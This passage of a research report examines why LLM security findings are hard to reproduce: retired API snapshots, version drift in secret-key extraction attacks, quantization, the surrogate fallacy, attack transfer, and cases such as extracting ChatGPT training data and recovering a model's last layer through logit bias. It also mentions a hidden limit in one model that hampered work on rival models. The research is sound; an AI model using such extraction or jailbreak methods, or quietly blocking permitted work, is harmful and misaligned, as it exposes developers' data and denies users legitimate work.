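| Evaluate a model | Measure the success rate of a fixed set of attacks | Only in principle, if the version stays fixed | Yes |
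| Compare models | Find out which of two models resists the attacks better | Only in principle, if someone also solves credit assignment | Yes |
| Explain behavior from outputs | Find out whether a training method made refusals more reliable | Only in principle, if someone solves all three problems | Yes |
| Explain behavior from internal activity | Trace refusals to particular parts of the model | No | Sometimes; the training data or code may also be necessary |

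Attack success rates belong in the rows marked "only in principle", so that verdict applies to much of security research. The "yes" for open weights also has conditions. A publisher can update or delete a downloadable model, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded it and to keep a copy if they can. Researchers also need to report their software and hardware. If the training data is secret, they may not know whether it included the test.

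### Codex and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known example of the versioning problem is OpenAI's withdrawal of Codex in March 2023. The company announced on a Monday that support would end by Thursday. Kapoor and Narayanan searched the abstracts of computer science preprints written after August 2021 and found 96 that mentioned Codex. In their AI Snake Oil post, they said this was probably an undercount because it left out papers published elsewhere and papers still in draft. But some of the 96 may have discussed Codex without running it. About a hundred affected papers is a fair estimate, though Kapoor and Narayanan also refer to hundreds.

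OpenAI told users to move to GPT-3.5, which was worse than Codex in some settings. The company then offered approved researchers continued access to Codex, but only "for a limited period of time", and did not say how long. Its newer models came with dated snapshots, but at the time OpenAI maintained each snapshot for only three months.

In the summer of 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks: identifying prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. The prime number task attracted the most attention because scores differed by as much as 60 percent between snapshots, according to Michaelov and colleagues. Some enthusiasts took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

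Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointing out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model could get a perfect score by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without checking any of the numbers. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and excluded small factors so that the last digit would not give the answer away. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime", while GPT-3.5 had switched in the other direction. All four versions were about equally bad at the task.

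The reported decline in coding had a similar explanation. The June version of GPT-4 added text around its code. The test counted an answer as a failure if it would not run exactly as written, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do when prompted in the right way, from its behavior, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Developers create capabilities mainly during the long and expensive first stage of training, then change behavior through cheaper, frequent fine-tuning. On their account, the study had found changed behavior but no evidence of lost capability. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse overall.

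The reply is convincing about GPT-4's arithmetic, but security researchers still have a reproducibility problem. Refusing a request is a behavior, so an update can sharply change a jailbreak's success rate without changing the model's capabilities. Security tests can also repeat the prime-number mistake. If a test contains only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, and an update that makes a model refuse more requests of every kind looks like an improvement in judgment.

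The two sides could have this argument because OpenAI still offered both snapshots and because Chen, Zaharia and Zou had made their experiments easy to reproduce. Neither GPT-3.5 snapshot is still available. Simon Willison (2023) doubted at the time that GPT-4 had become weaker, but suggested that the lack of release notes might be the more important problem, since developers were building on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months.

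### Papers that don't identify their model

Many researchers don't record which version they tested, even when they could. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Roughly half examined the security or safety of language models, and the rest used models for security work such as finding flaws in code. Two reviewers judged each paper independently and then settled their differences. They could not identify the exact model from the description in 53 papers (73.6 percent), or for part of the work in another nine (12.5 percent). None of the 62 papers discussed the omission.

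These percentages don't measure how much closed models reduce reproducibility. The reviewers marked a paper down for omitting an API snapshot, but also for not stating which version of a downloadable model it used or how much that model had been compressed. Many authors who wrote "GPT-4" could easily have written "gpt-4-0613" instead.

To find out whether the omission matters, Evertz and colleagues attacked ten OpenAI snapshots. They gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and then made 1,000 attempts to extract it, spread evenly over 16 types of attack. An attempt succeeded if the key appeared in the reply. They needed only ordinary API access. The last column below gives the gap between the highest and lowest success rates for each model name, in standard errors. A standard error is the typical size of the random error in such a gap, and a gap of less than about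 two standard errors could easily be chance.

| Name a paper might use | Success rates of its snapshots, oldest first | Largest gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63%, 16.11% | 8.6 |
| GPT-4 | 9.56%, 8.05% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% | 2.7 |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gap is 0.1611 − 0.0463 = 0.1148. If the trials are independent, its standard error is √(0.1611 × 0.8389/1000 + 0.0463 × 0.9537/1000), or about 0.0134, so the gap is about 8.6 standard errors. The trials are probably not fully independent, because attempts of the same type tend to succeed or fail together. But even if each set of 1,000 trials carried only as much information as 100 independent ones, the gap would still be about 2.7 standard errors.

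Suppose a team measures how often its attacks succeed on the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot, adds a defense that does nothing, and accidentally runs the second test on the older snapshot. Successes would fall from about 161 to 46 in 1,000, and the team would report that its defense stops 71 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If a company instead moved a general model name from the older snapshot to the newer one without announcing it, the success rate would more than triple, and a researcher might credit an adjustment to the attack.

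Evertz and colleagues call the differences for the other models smaller but still notable, though chance could explain those for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The GPT-4o result compares about ten successes with one or two. The experiment shows that the choice of snapshot can matter a great deal, but not that it usually does. Researchers can't tell in advance whether it will matter, so naming the snapshot is always worthwhile.

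In a second experiment, Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published method for detecting hateful tweets whose original paper had named its model only as GPT-4. The method caught 82 percent of the hateful tweets with gpt-4-0613, 41 percent with gpt-4-0125-preview, and 62 percent with gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The newer models applied a stricter definition of hate and classified some abusive tweets as merely toxic. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the three models are not versions of one product, and Evertz and colleagues list the second under GPT-4 Turbo in their attack results. But a reader who knows only that a paper used "GPT-4" can't rule any of them out.

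All of these models are old. OpenAI now recommends one of its GPT-6 models as a replacement for GPT-4o, and the results don't measure how much current models vary between snapshots. The experiment is also becoming impossible to repeat. OpenAI scheduled eight of the ten snapshots, including both versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for shutdown by October 23, 2026 (*Deprecations*), and later scheduled the other two for January 14, 2027.

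### Open models vary too

Two teams that download the same model may still run different versions of it. Many people use a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits to fit the model on a cheaper computer. Evertz and colleagues ran the same secret-key test on open models at several levels of quantization. With Ollama's version of CodeLlama 7b, a small Meta model for writing code, 18.21 percent of attacks succeeded without quantization and 69.52 percent at 2 bits. This gap is far larger than the one between the two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots.

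Even the number of bits doesn't fully identify a model. At 4 bits, attacks succeeded 15.49 percent of the time on Ollama's version and 58.16 percent of the time on TheBloke's. More compression didn't always make a model more vulnerable. Ollama's version of Llama 2 leaked the key in 6.14 percent of attempts without quantization and in 1.61 percent at 2 bits. A heavily compressed model may be worse at repeating a key correctly, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

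A careless paper about an open model can therefore be as hard to reproduce as a careless one about a closed model. Researchers can prevent this with an open model by naming the exact file and keeping a copy, but with a closed model they can't record the level of quantization unless the company tells them. Quantization could also vary behind an API without any visible sign, although the CodeLlama results are not evidence that companies do this.

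### Missing files and retired models

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published experiments. Of 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete. Only five of the 18 studies ran well enough to repeat. The team repeated each one up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and checked whether the published figures fell within a 95 percent interval calculated from the new results. None of the five studies was fully reproducible, though two were partly reproducible.

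The widest gap came from a study of translating programs between programming languages. The original paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9 percent of Python programs successfully, but the interval from 15 new runs was 45.6 to 55.3 percent. The paper had not named a snapshot, so the team used gpt-4-0613. The discrepancy could come from the model, changes to the surrounding software or a mistake in the original figure, and nobody can now tell which.

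A study of how well GPT-3.5 finds security flaws in code did better, and about two-thirds of its results looked reproducible. But some of the new results varied widely between runs on a single snapshot. In one setup, precision (the share of flagged code that really was vulnerable) ranged from 50 to 82 percent. The published figure of 75.2 percent falls within that range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible figure. A second team can therefore learn little from a single run, even with the right snapshot.

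Most of the failures had causes other than the models being closed. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 had gaps that the team considered beyond repair. Eight identified the model only by a label such as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Among the 18 studies that had looked promising, six lacked files, six had problems with supporting software versions, and five had errors in their code. Five had used models that OpenAI had since retired.

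Two of those five studies still ran in part, so retired models affected three of the 13 studies that could not be repeated at all. Angermeir and colleagues list at least one other fault for each of the three, but their list doesn't show which fault mattered most.

A retired model is nevertheless the hardest fault to repair. A patient programmer can find an old software library, and the team rebuilt one study's missing evaluation code from its documentation, but nobody outside OpenAI can restore a model it has withdrawn. One of the five runnable studies relied mostly on code-davinci-002, a version of Codex, so the team could repeat only the smaller part that used GPT-3.5. The replication now has the same problem, because OpenAI's shutdown date for its two snapshots, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and gpt-4-0613, passed on October 23, 2026.

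Five studies are too few to estimate how often research on closed models fails to reproduce, and most of the original 85 papers were about software engineering rather than security. Angermeir and colleagues also left out papers that used no OpenAI model, so they had no comparison group of studies on open models. Missing files would probably have prevented many of those from being reproduced too.

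### Making experiments on closed models repeatable

The easiest remedy is for authors to report what they used. Evertz and colleagues ask for the exact model version, the method and date of access, the form of the prompts, the settings and any processing of the output. Michaelov and colleagues want conferences to consider a mandatory checklist, and would let reviewers reject a paper that draws conclusions a closed model can't support. Someone also has to check what authors report. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, awards a badge to papers with reusable code and data. When Angermeir and colleagues examined papers with that badge a year later, half did not meet its requirements.

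A precise snapshot name is useful only while the company keeps the snapshot running. OpenAI gave Codex users three days' notice. It now promises at least six months before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialized variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. But on October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down the remaining GPT-4o snapshots and GPT-4.1. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but the company's deprecations page gives no such reason for these models.

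Newer snapshots are also due to be retired sooner after release. Going by the date in its name, gpt-4-0613 was more than three years old at its scheduled shutdown. The main GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 snapshots will each be about 16 months old at theirs. If a team starts testing one of these newer snapshots on the day of its release, works for four months and waits a year for publication, the paper will come out at about the time the snapshot is shut down.

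Studies that use only the chat page have even less time. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives March 11, 2026, as the date GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT, more than a year before its planned removal from the API. Users can sometimes get a withdrawn model restored. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had previously brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT because some paying subscribers needed more time and preferred it. Researchers who need an old model to check a paper, however, are a much smaller group of customers.

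Even while a snapshot is available, outsiders have to trust that it stays the same, because they have no independent way to verify it. Angermeir and colleagues report that OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect the output of a pinned model, which the user selects by its dated name. They had hoped to test this, but too few of the studies they repeated had named a snapshot. The promise provides some of the assurance that Michaelov and colleagues want from companies.

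A long-lived research endpoint would be an API address where a company keeps an old model running for people who need to check results. Bucknall and Trager included stable versions in their proposal for a research API, and OpenAI's temporary access program for Codex was a weak version of the idea. OpenAI also says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown by contacting its sales team. That might suit a bank with old software to maintain, but a doctoral student who wants to rerun one experiment needs a cheaper option with a known end date.

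Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) acknowledges that retiring models has downsides even when their replacements are better. The company promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi praises this as more than other laboratories have done but stresses that people still need a practical way to use the old models.

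Researchers can still use Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model remains available to paying users of Anthropic's chat service and, on request, through the API. Anthropic says it intends to approve requests liberally. It has not committed to keeping other retired models available in this way, because the cost of serving old models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

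That cost applies to keeping every model available all the time. Checking a paper may take only a few days of computing, so a company could occasionally load a preserved model and run a queue of replication requests. Anthropic hasn't promised to do this, but its decision to keep the weights keeps it possible. The company would also need to preserve the settings, hidden instructions and filters from the original period, or researchers would get the old model inside a different product.

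If authors publish every input and output, other people can still check the scoring, look for odd patterns and recalculate the results after the model is gone. Narayanan and Kapoor did some of this in the GPT-4 dispute, when they read the stored answers and saw that the model listed possible factors without testing them. Scoring is often disputed in security research because people disagree about whether a vague or useless answer counts as a successful jailbreak. Authors who can't safely publish harmful output could share it privately with reviewers. Authors should also keep their own copies of their logs, because hosted services can close. OpenAI scheduled the service where customers could store and run their tests for shutdown on November 30, 2026.

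Researchers can't use logs to find out how a retired model would have answered a new question or whether a model changed halfway through a study. To detect such a change, they can send the same test inputs at regular intervals and compare the results. With about 110 independent trials in each round, a standard statistical test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change as large as the gap between the two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots. For the same chance of detecting a change as small as the one between the two GPT-4 snapshots, they would need about 5,500 trials in each round.

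Regular testing of this kind can show that something changed, but not what the company did or why. It also covers only the behavior that the testers thought to include, so a general test set could easily miss a limit like the one Anthropic hid in Claude Fable 5, which affected work on rival language models. Repeated tests are therefore better at proving that a model changed than that it stayed the same.

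Researchers can also run the same experiment on an open model alongside the closed one. Half of the 85 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined had no such comparison. If a team repeating the study years later gets the original result on the open model, the code and scoring probably still work, and a different result on the company's current model is more likely to reflect a change in the model. If the open-model result has changed too, the team should look for a fault in the software before attributing the difference to a change in the closed model. Angermeir and colleagues did not test whether such comparisons make studies easier to reproduce. Researchers also can't treat the open model as a substitute for the missing closed one without separate evidence that the two respond to attacks in the same way. Evertz and colleagues call doing so without that evidence the surrogate fallacy.

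## Whether findings on open models hold for closed ones

How much closed releases hinder security research depends largely on whether open models can stand in for closed ones. That varies with how specific the finding is, since a broad weakness can transfer from an open model to a closed one even when an attack's success rate doesn't. The finding that language models can mistake text in a document for an instruction probably holds for nearly any model that receives its instructions and documents as one stream of tokens. A finding that an attack succeeds 21 percent of the time describes one model under one set of conditions.

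### Why models share some weaknesses and not others

Most language models have similar designs and learn from much of the same public web text. Developers also train them to refuse requests in similar ways. If two companies write most of their refusal examples in English, for instance, their models may have the same gaps in other languages, and an attack that exploits those gaps has a good chance of working on both.

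Developers can also train one model on another's output. The developers of Vicuna, an open model from 2023, fine-tuned Meta's Llama on about 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations. Evertz and colleagues warn that a model trained on generated text can inherit the behaviors, biases and errors of the model that generated it. Inheriting them is bad for quality, but it would make Vicuna a better surrogate for ChatGPT.

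A similar relationship may exist between newer models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspect that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Even if it is true, the copied output may have been mostly programming, with few refusals. GLM-5.2 would then have learned the closed models' skills without their safeguards.

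Even closely related models can differ greatly in how often attacks on them succeed. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further on code, so the two share a design and most of their training. In the secret-key test that Evertz and colleagues ran, attacks succeeded about three times as often on Ollama's uncompressed version of CodeLlama 7b as on its Llama 2 7b. The gap was narrower with TheBloke's versions, at 19.39 percent for CodeLlama and 11.22 percent for Llama 2. If researchers can't safely assume that findings on Llama 2 hold for a model built from it, they should be more careful still about applying them to GPT-4. Michaelov and colleagues add that a model's internal state can change abruptly when its developer adds more training data, even from similar sources, and that nobody can predict when this will happen.

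Size is another obstacle. A small model may resist a complicated prompt injection only because it can't follow the attacker's instructions, while a larger model follows them. Researchers who use the small model as a surrogate will then underestimate the danger to larger models. Larger open models reduce this problem, but many universities can't afford to run them. Michaelov and colleagues point to a European research service and its American counterpart, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers free access to the internal activity of widely used open models.

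The filters, hidden instructions and tools in a closed product can also change the outcome. Hidden instructions, for example, may make the model more cautious or give an attacker something to steal. A model without tools that follows a malicious instruction only writes text, whereas an assistant with access to someone's email can also send messages.

Researchers can imitate such a product by adding their own filter, instructions and tools to an open model, then removing them one at a time to see which part stops an attack. This helps them learn what a filter can do in general, but they can't reliably use it to predict whether a particular company's filter will work, because they don't know how the company built the real product.

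### What researchers do with open weights

Despite these problems, open models are popular in research because people can do much more with them. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) studied these uses for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They reviewed about 550 papers whose title or abstract named one of eight families of open models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen. They kept the 258, published between 2019 and 2024, that needed access to the weights, and sorted what the researchers had done into seven uses. Papers from any field were eligible, but most were in computer science and AI. The last column of the table below adds a security example for each use.

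| Use of the weights | Share of papers | Could an API support it? | A security question it could help answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: adapting a model to a task | 67% | In a limited form | Do refusals survive further training? |
| Examination: studying a model's internals | 27% | In a very limited form | Which parts of a model produce a refusal? |
| Compression: making a model smaller or cheaper to run | 27% | No | Does a compressed copy still refuse? |
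| Modification: other changes to a model | 16% | No | Can editing a few layers block jailbreaks? |
| Continued pretraining: adding broad knowledge with a large dataset | 8% | No | How much poisoned text does it take to plant a backdoor? |
| Combination: joining models or parts of models | 8% | No | Does merging two models weaken their safeguards? |
| Hardware benchmarking: testing models on different machines | 1% | No | Can a phone run a model and its filter together? |

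The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many papers used the weights in several ways. For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3 and found 129 that used them. All 129 used prompting, or sending inputs and studying the outputs. The reviewers searched separately for papers that fine-tuned closed models and found eight, all on OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

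The study used OpenAI's fine-tuning service as its standard for what an API can do. In June 2025, the service accepted a file of up to 512 megabytes, offered a few settings and returned three measures of training progress. Researchers could not see what had changed inside the model or try a new training technique. Most of the fine-tuning research in the sample could not have been done with the service. OpenAI is now closing it, so even this limited option is disappearing for the company's models.

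Miller and colleagues deliberately left out papers that only prompted an open model, since researchers can also prompt closed ones. So 67 percent is the share of papers needing weights that used them for fine-tuning, and the share among all research on open models must be lower. The sample also favors well-cited papers and stops at models released by April 2024. It is good evidence of the range of experiments that weights allow, but weaker evidence of how common each one is.

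Some of the papers concern security directly. Researchers in Singapore identified layers critical to safety in Llama 2 and Mistral models, then edited those layers. The edited models resisted jailbreaks and still performed well on harmless requests. Another team, with white-box access to a model that accepts images, controlled its output in more than 80 percent of attempts by altering the image.

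Only Anthropic and OpenAI can look for the same layers in their own closed models, Claude and GPT. A defensive method is useful to these developers even if the original measurements don't carry over, because they can try it on their own models and measure again. Customers and independent researchers have to rely on the developer's report of the results.

### The surrogate fallacy in published research

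Evertz and colleagues call it the "surrogate fallacy" when researchers extend findings from particular models to others, often larger and more capable ones, without enough testing. They reviewed 72 papers and found it in 34, or 47.2 percent. It appeared throughout 14 of those papers and in part of the work in 19, and they judged it likely in the remaining one. Only five of the 34 discussed the problem.

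That figure of nearly half includes papers that tested an open model and then made claims about a closed one, but also papers that extended a result to an untested level of quantization, or from an API to a chat page. The reviewers could mark the fallacy as partly present if a paper tested only a few models and then made a vague claim about what "LLMs" can't do. They also agreed less about this problem than about any of the other eight they looked for, scoring 0.27 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Another group of reviewers might well have counted 25 papers or 40.

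Wrongly assuming that findings on open models hold for closed ones does more damage in security than in most other fields. A small difference in how well an open and a closed model summarize news articles rarely matters. But an attacker needs only one input that works, and whether it works can depend on details such as the exact examples a developer used in refusal training. Evertz and colleagues therefore call it methodologically flawed to extrapolate from small open models to large proprietary ones. A company that does so might spend months on an attack that never threatened its product, or adopt a defense that stopped attacks on a small Llama model but does little for a model with different weaknesses.

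In their secret-key test, attacks succeeded 21.18 percent of the time on an uncompressed copy of Llama 3.1 8b, 16.11 percent on the newer of the two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots, and 0.10 to 1.01 percent on the three GPT-4o snapshots. The Llama rate would have been a fairly close prediction for that GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot, but at least 20 times too high for the GPT-4o snapshots. A researcher without access to the closed models could not have known which case applied.

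### How to measure transfer

This test compares average rates and does not measure whether attacks transfer between models. Evertz and colleagues gave every model the same 16 types of attack, rather than developing an attack on one model and trying it on another. Their averages also don't show whether the same attacks succeeded on different models, since two models could each fail 10 percent of the time and have no weakness in common.

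In 2023, researchers found that some attacks developed on open models also worked on closed ones. Companies have since replaced those models and many of their safeguards. The finding still proves that attacks can transfer, but it is a poor guide to how often they do now.

A transfer test needs the result of each attack on both models. Suppose a team tries 200 attacks, of which 80 succeed on an open model and 20 on a closed one. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, about 8 of the 80 would also work on the closed model, because it fails 10 percent of the time overall. Suppose that 18 of them do:

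| | Succeeds on the closed model | Fails on the closed model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on the open model | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Fails on the open model | 2 | 118 | 120 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

In this invented example, 18 of the 80 attacks that work on the open model also work on the closed one (22.5 percent), compared with 2 of the 120 that fail on the open model (1.7 percent). Testing on the open model therefore helps researchers find attacks worth trying on the closed one, but it overstates the closed model's overall success rate by a factor of four.

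The transfer rate is quite different in the opposite direction. Of the 20 attacks that work on the closed model, 18 (90 percent) also work on the open one. A researcher who finds a flaw through a chat page would therefore very likely be able to reproduce it in an open model, whose internals can be examined. Because the two rates differ, researchers who report a transfer rate should specify its direction.

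The team should also send each harmful request without the attack. If the closed model answers the plain request, its answer to the disguised version isn't evidence that the attack transferred. A failed transfer doesn't show that the model itself resists the attack, because a filter may have blocked it. If so, a customer who reaches the same model through a service with different filters may still be exposed.

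Some findings have held for both open and closed models. Miller and colleagues describe a study of how fine-tuning weakens safeguards in the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open Llama 2. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples designed to weaken safeguards made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at refusing harmful requests, and a harmless dataset of about 50,000 examples also weakened safeguards. In another study, GPT-3 and the first Llama both showed the "reversal curse", failing to infer that B is A after training on statements of the form "A is B".

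Both findings concern the effects of training, where one would expect models to behave alike. They are also two examples from a report about something else, so they can't show what share of findings transfer. But the researchers avoided the surrogate fallacy by running the closed model too. They could do this because both experiments fitted within the limits of OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

### How far open models lag behind

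The strongest open models are now close to the strongest closed ones in ability. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its index of ability, which combines many tests. That is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Single comparisons like this are rough, because Epoch AI gives Kimi's score an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159.

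Estimates of the lag tend to be longer for computer security. In July 2026 AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* names the open models tested as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese. The low end of the range comes from narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The high end comes from longer exercises in simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open models. The gap may not be closing steadily, though, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate from October 2026 that puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber ability.

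Other testers disagree about how far open models trail closed ones. According to Axios, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering software flaws. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models overall. It also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber work at its release, but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

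The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, but not for a private one. The post also mentions that private tests could overstate the gap. People who run them on Chinese models may use outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and poor hosting makes a model look weaker.

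All of these estimates concern the best open models, which few university groups run. Most of the models in the CSET study had between 7 and 70 billion weights, and the open models in the secret-key test had 7 or 8 billion. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models of up to a year earlier. The open model a student uses as a surrogate may therefore be much more than four months behind the closed product, and further behind by the time the paper appears.

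### Why similar ability doesn't mean similar safeguards

A four-month lag in capability doesn't measure what models refuse to do or how well they resist attempts to change that. A developer can catch up in programming and mathematics without spending any more time on refusal training. Llama 3.1 8b is newer and more capable than Llama 2 7b, but it leaked its secret key more than three times as often when both were run in Ollama's uncompressed versions.

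The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts the capability of open models with their safety. The Decoder reports that open models' safeguards are easy to bypass because no one controls access to the models. Both accounts are believable, but in any comparison between a downloaded model and a hosted product, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the models, since filters may account for part of it.

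As open models get closer to closed ones in ability, researchers have less reason to worry that a surrogate resists an attack only because it can't understand the attack. They can also study longer tasks, such as reading documents and using tools for hours, although AISI found open models furthest behind on these tasks.

Researchers can get much of the benefit of a surrogate by developing an attack or defense on an open model and then testing it on the closed models they want to make claims about. This test needs only black-box access. If they can't run it, Evertz and colleagues advise them to limit their claims to the models they tested. Researchers who want to make claims about language models in general should test a varied and representative set, and acknowledge that newer models may behave differently.

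Developers that release both open and closed models could help researchers judge how far to trust an open model as a stand-in for a closed one. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before the closed GPT-5. The two may share training methods, but they score about 9 points apart on Epoch AI's index, and outsiders can't tell how similar their refusal training was. OpenAI could run the same attacks on both models and publish which ones succeeded on each, without releasing GPT-5's weights.

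## What companies and universities have learned together

A developer can look up facts about a closed model that outsiders can only estimate, while outsiders may ask questions that the developer has overlooked or would rather not raise. Several of the best-known findings in language model security came from teams that included both. A company might still have found these flaws by itself, or a university group might have found them with an ordinary API account. The best evidence on whether the two sides needed each other comes from cases where someone did the same work alone.

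### Training data recovered from ChatGPT

Company and university researchers were already studying GPT-2 together in 2020. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), from Google, OpenAI, Apple and four American universities, recovered hundreds of passages of GPT-2's training data word for word, including some that appeared in only one training document. The researchers had to check by hand whether each passage came from the training data, which limited how many they could confirm.

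Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated the process of checking whether a model's output came from its training data. They worked at Google DeepMind and five universities, and none worked at OpenAI, whose chatbot they tested. They began with nine open models whose training data is public. They generated a billion tokens from each model and used software to find stretches of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in the training data. Depending on the model, between 0.2 and 1.4 percent of the output matched. The earlier attacks had therefore worked much better than anyone realized, because researchers had no good way to recognize a success.

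OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so researchers checked the model's output against nine terabytes of public web text. Under existing attacks, GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed about 50 times as private as any earlier model. A new attack made it release training data 150 times as often as it normally did, and the researchers recovered more than 10,000 examples for $200.

The attack required only black-box access, so any customer could have sent the same inputs. The open models probably contributed more than any corporate partner, because the team could test its method on them and verify the answers. The attack did not work on the other commercial models that Nasr and colleagues tried.

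The team discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, told OpenAI on August 30, and waited 90 days before publishing so that the company could address it. In early August, several independent researchers with access to the model noticed the same odd behavior, but they lacked the means to recognize that the model was reproducing its training data.

### Part of a model recovered through its API

In 2024 a university team and a joint team from companies and universities found the same weakness at about the same time. The joint team, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* how they recovered the last layer of some OpenAI models. This layer's weights turn a model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. The team also recovered the models' width, the number of values that represent this state. Wider models usually have more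 weights in total, so the width is a clue to a model's size, which companies often keep secret. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the others worked at ETH Zurich, the University of Washington, McGill University and OpenAI.

The attack needed only an API with logit bias, a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. It was about ten times cheaper if the API also returned token probabilities. OpenAI gave permission in advance for tests on five models. Recovering the whole last layer cost $4 for the smallest model and $12 for the next. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team recovered only the width, which cost $200 for one and $800 for the other. OpenAI confirmed that both widths were exactly right and asked the team not to publish them. The team agreed and deleted the data it had collected.

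Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), at the University of Southern California, wrote *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* without a corporate partner. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated its width at 4,600 to 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data would push the estimate upward.

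The university team found the flaw without a company's help, but it couldn't check its estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width. The joint team was able to check its figures, and OpenAI confirmed the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the team couldn't publish them. The only figure for the model's width that readers can find in the two papers is therefore the university team's unconfirmed estimate.

The joint team also got the affected companies to address the weakness before publishing the paper. The team's web post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which has the same title as the paper, gives the timeline. The team notified the companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited requests that combined logit bias with token probabilities. The attack is still possible but considerably more expensive. Anthropic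 had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

### What the repair cost other researchers

Researchers had been using the same combination of features for their own measurements. OpenAI's API listed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but researchers could use logit bias to find the probability of a token outside that list. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, a security study from February 2024, relied on this technique. According to its appendix, by March a change to OpenAI's API had made the technique obsolete for the company's models.

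Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues (2024) may have run into the same restriction in *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations*. Their team at CISPA, a German center for information security, was comparing ways to adapt a model to private data without leaking it. They could not run one published method on newer GPT models, and they assumed, but did not confirm, that the defense against extraction was responsible.

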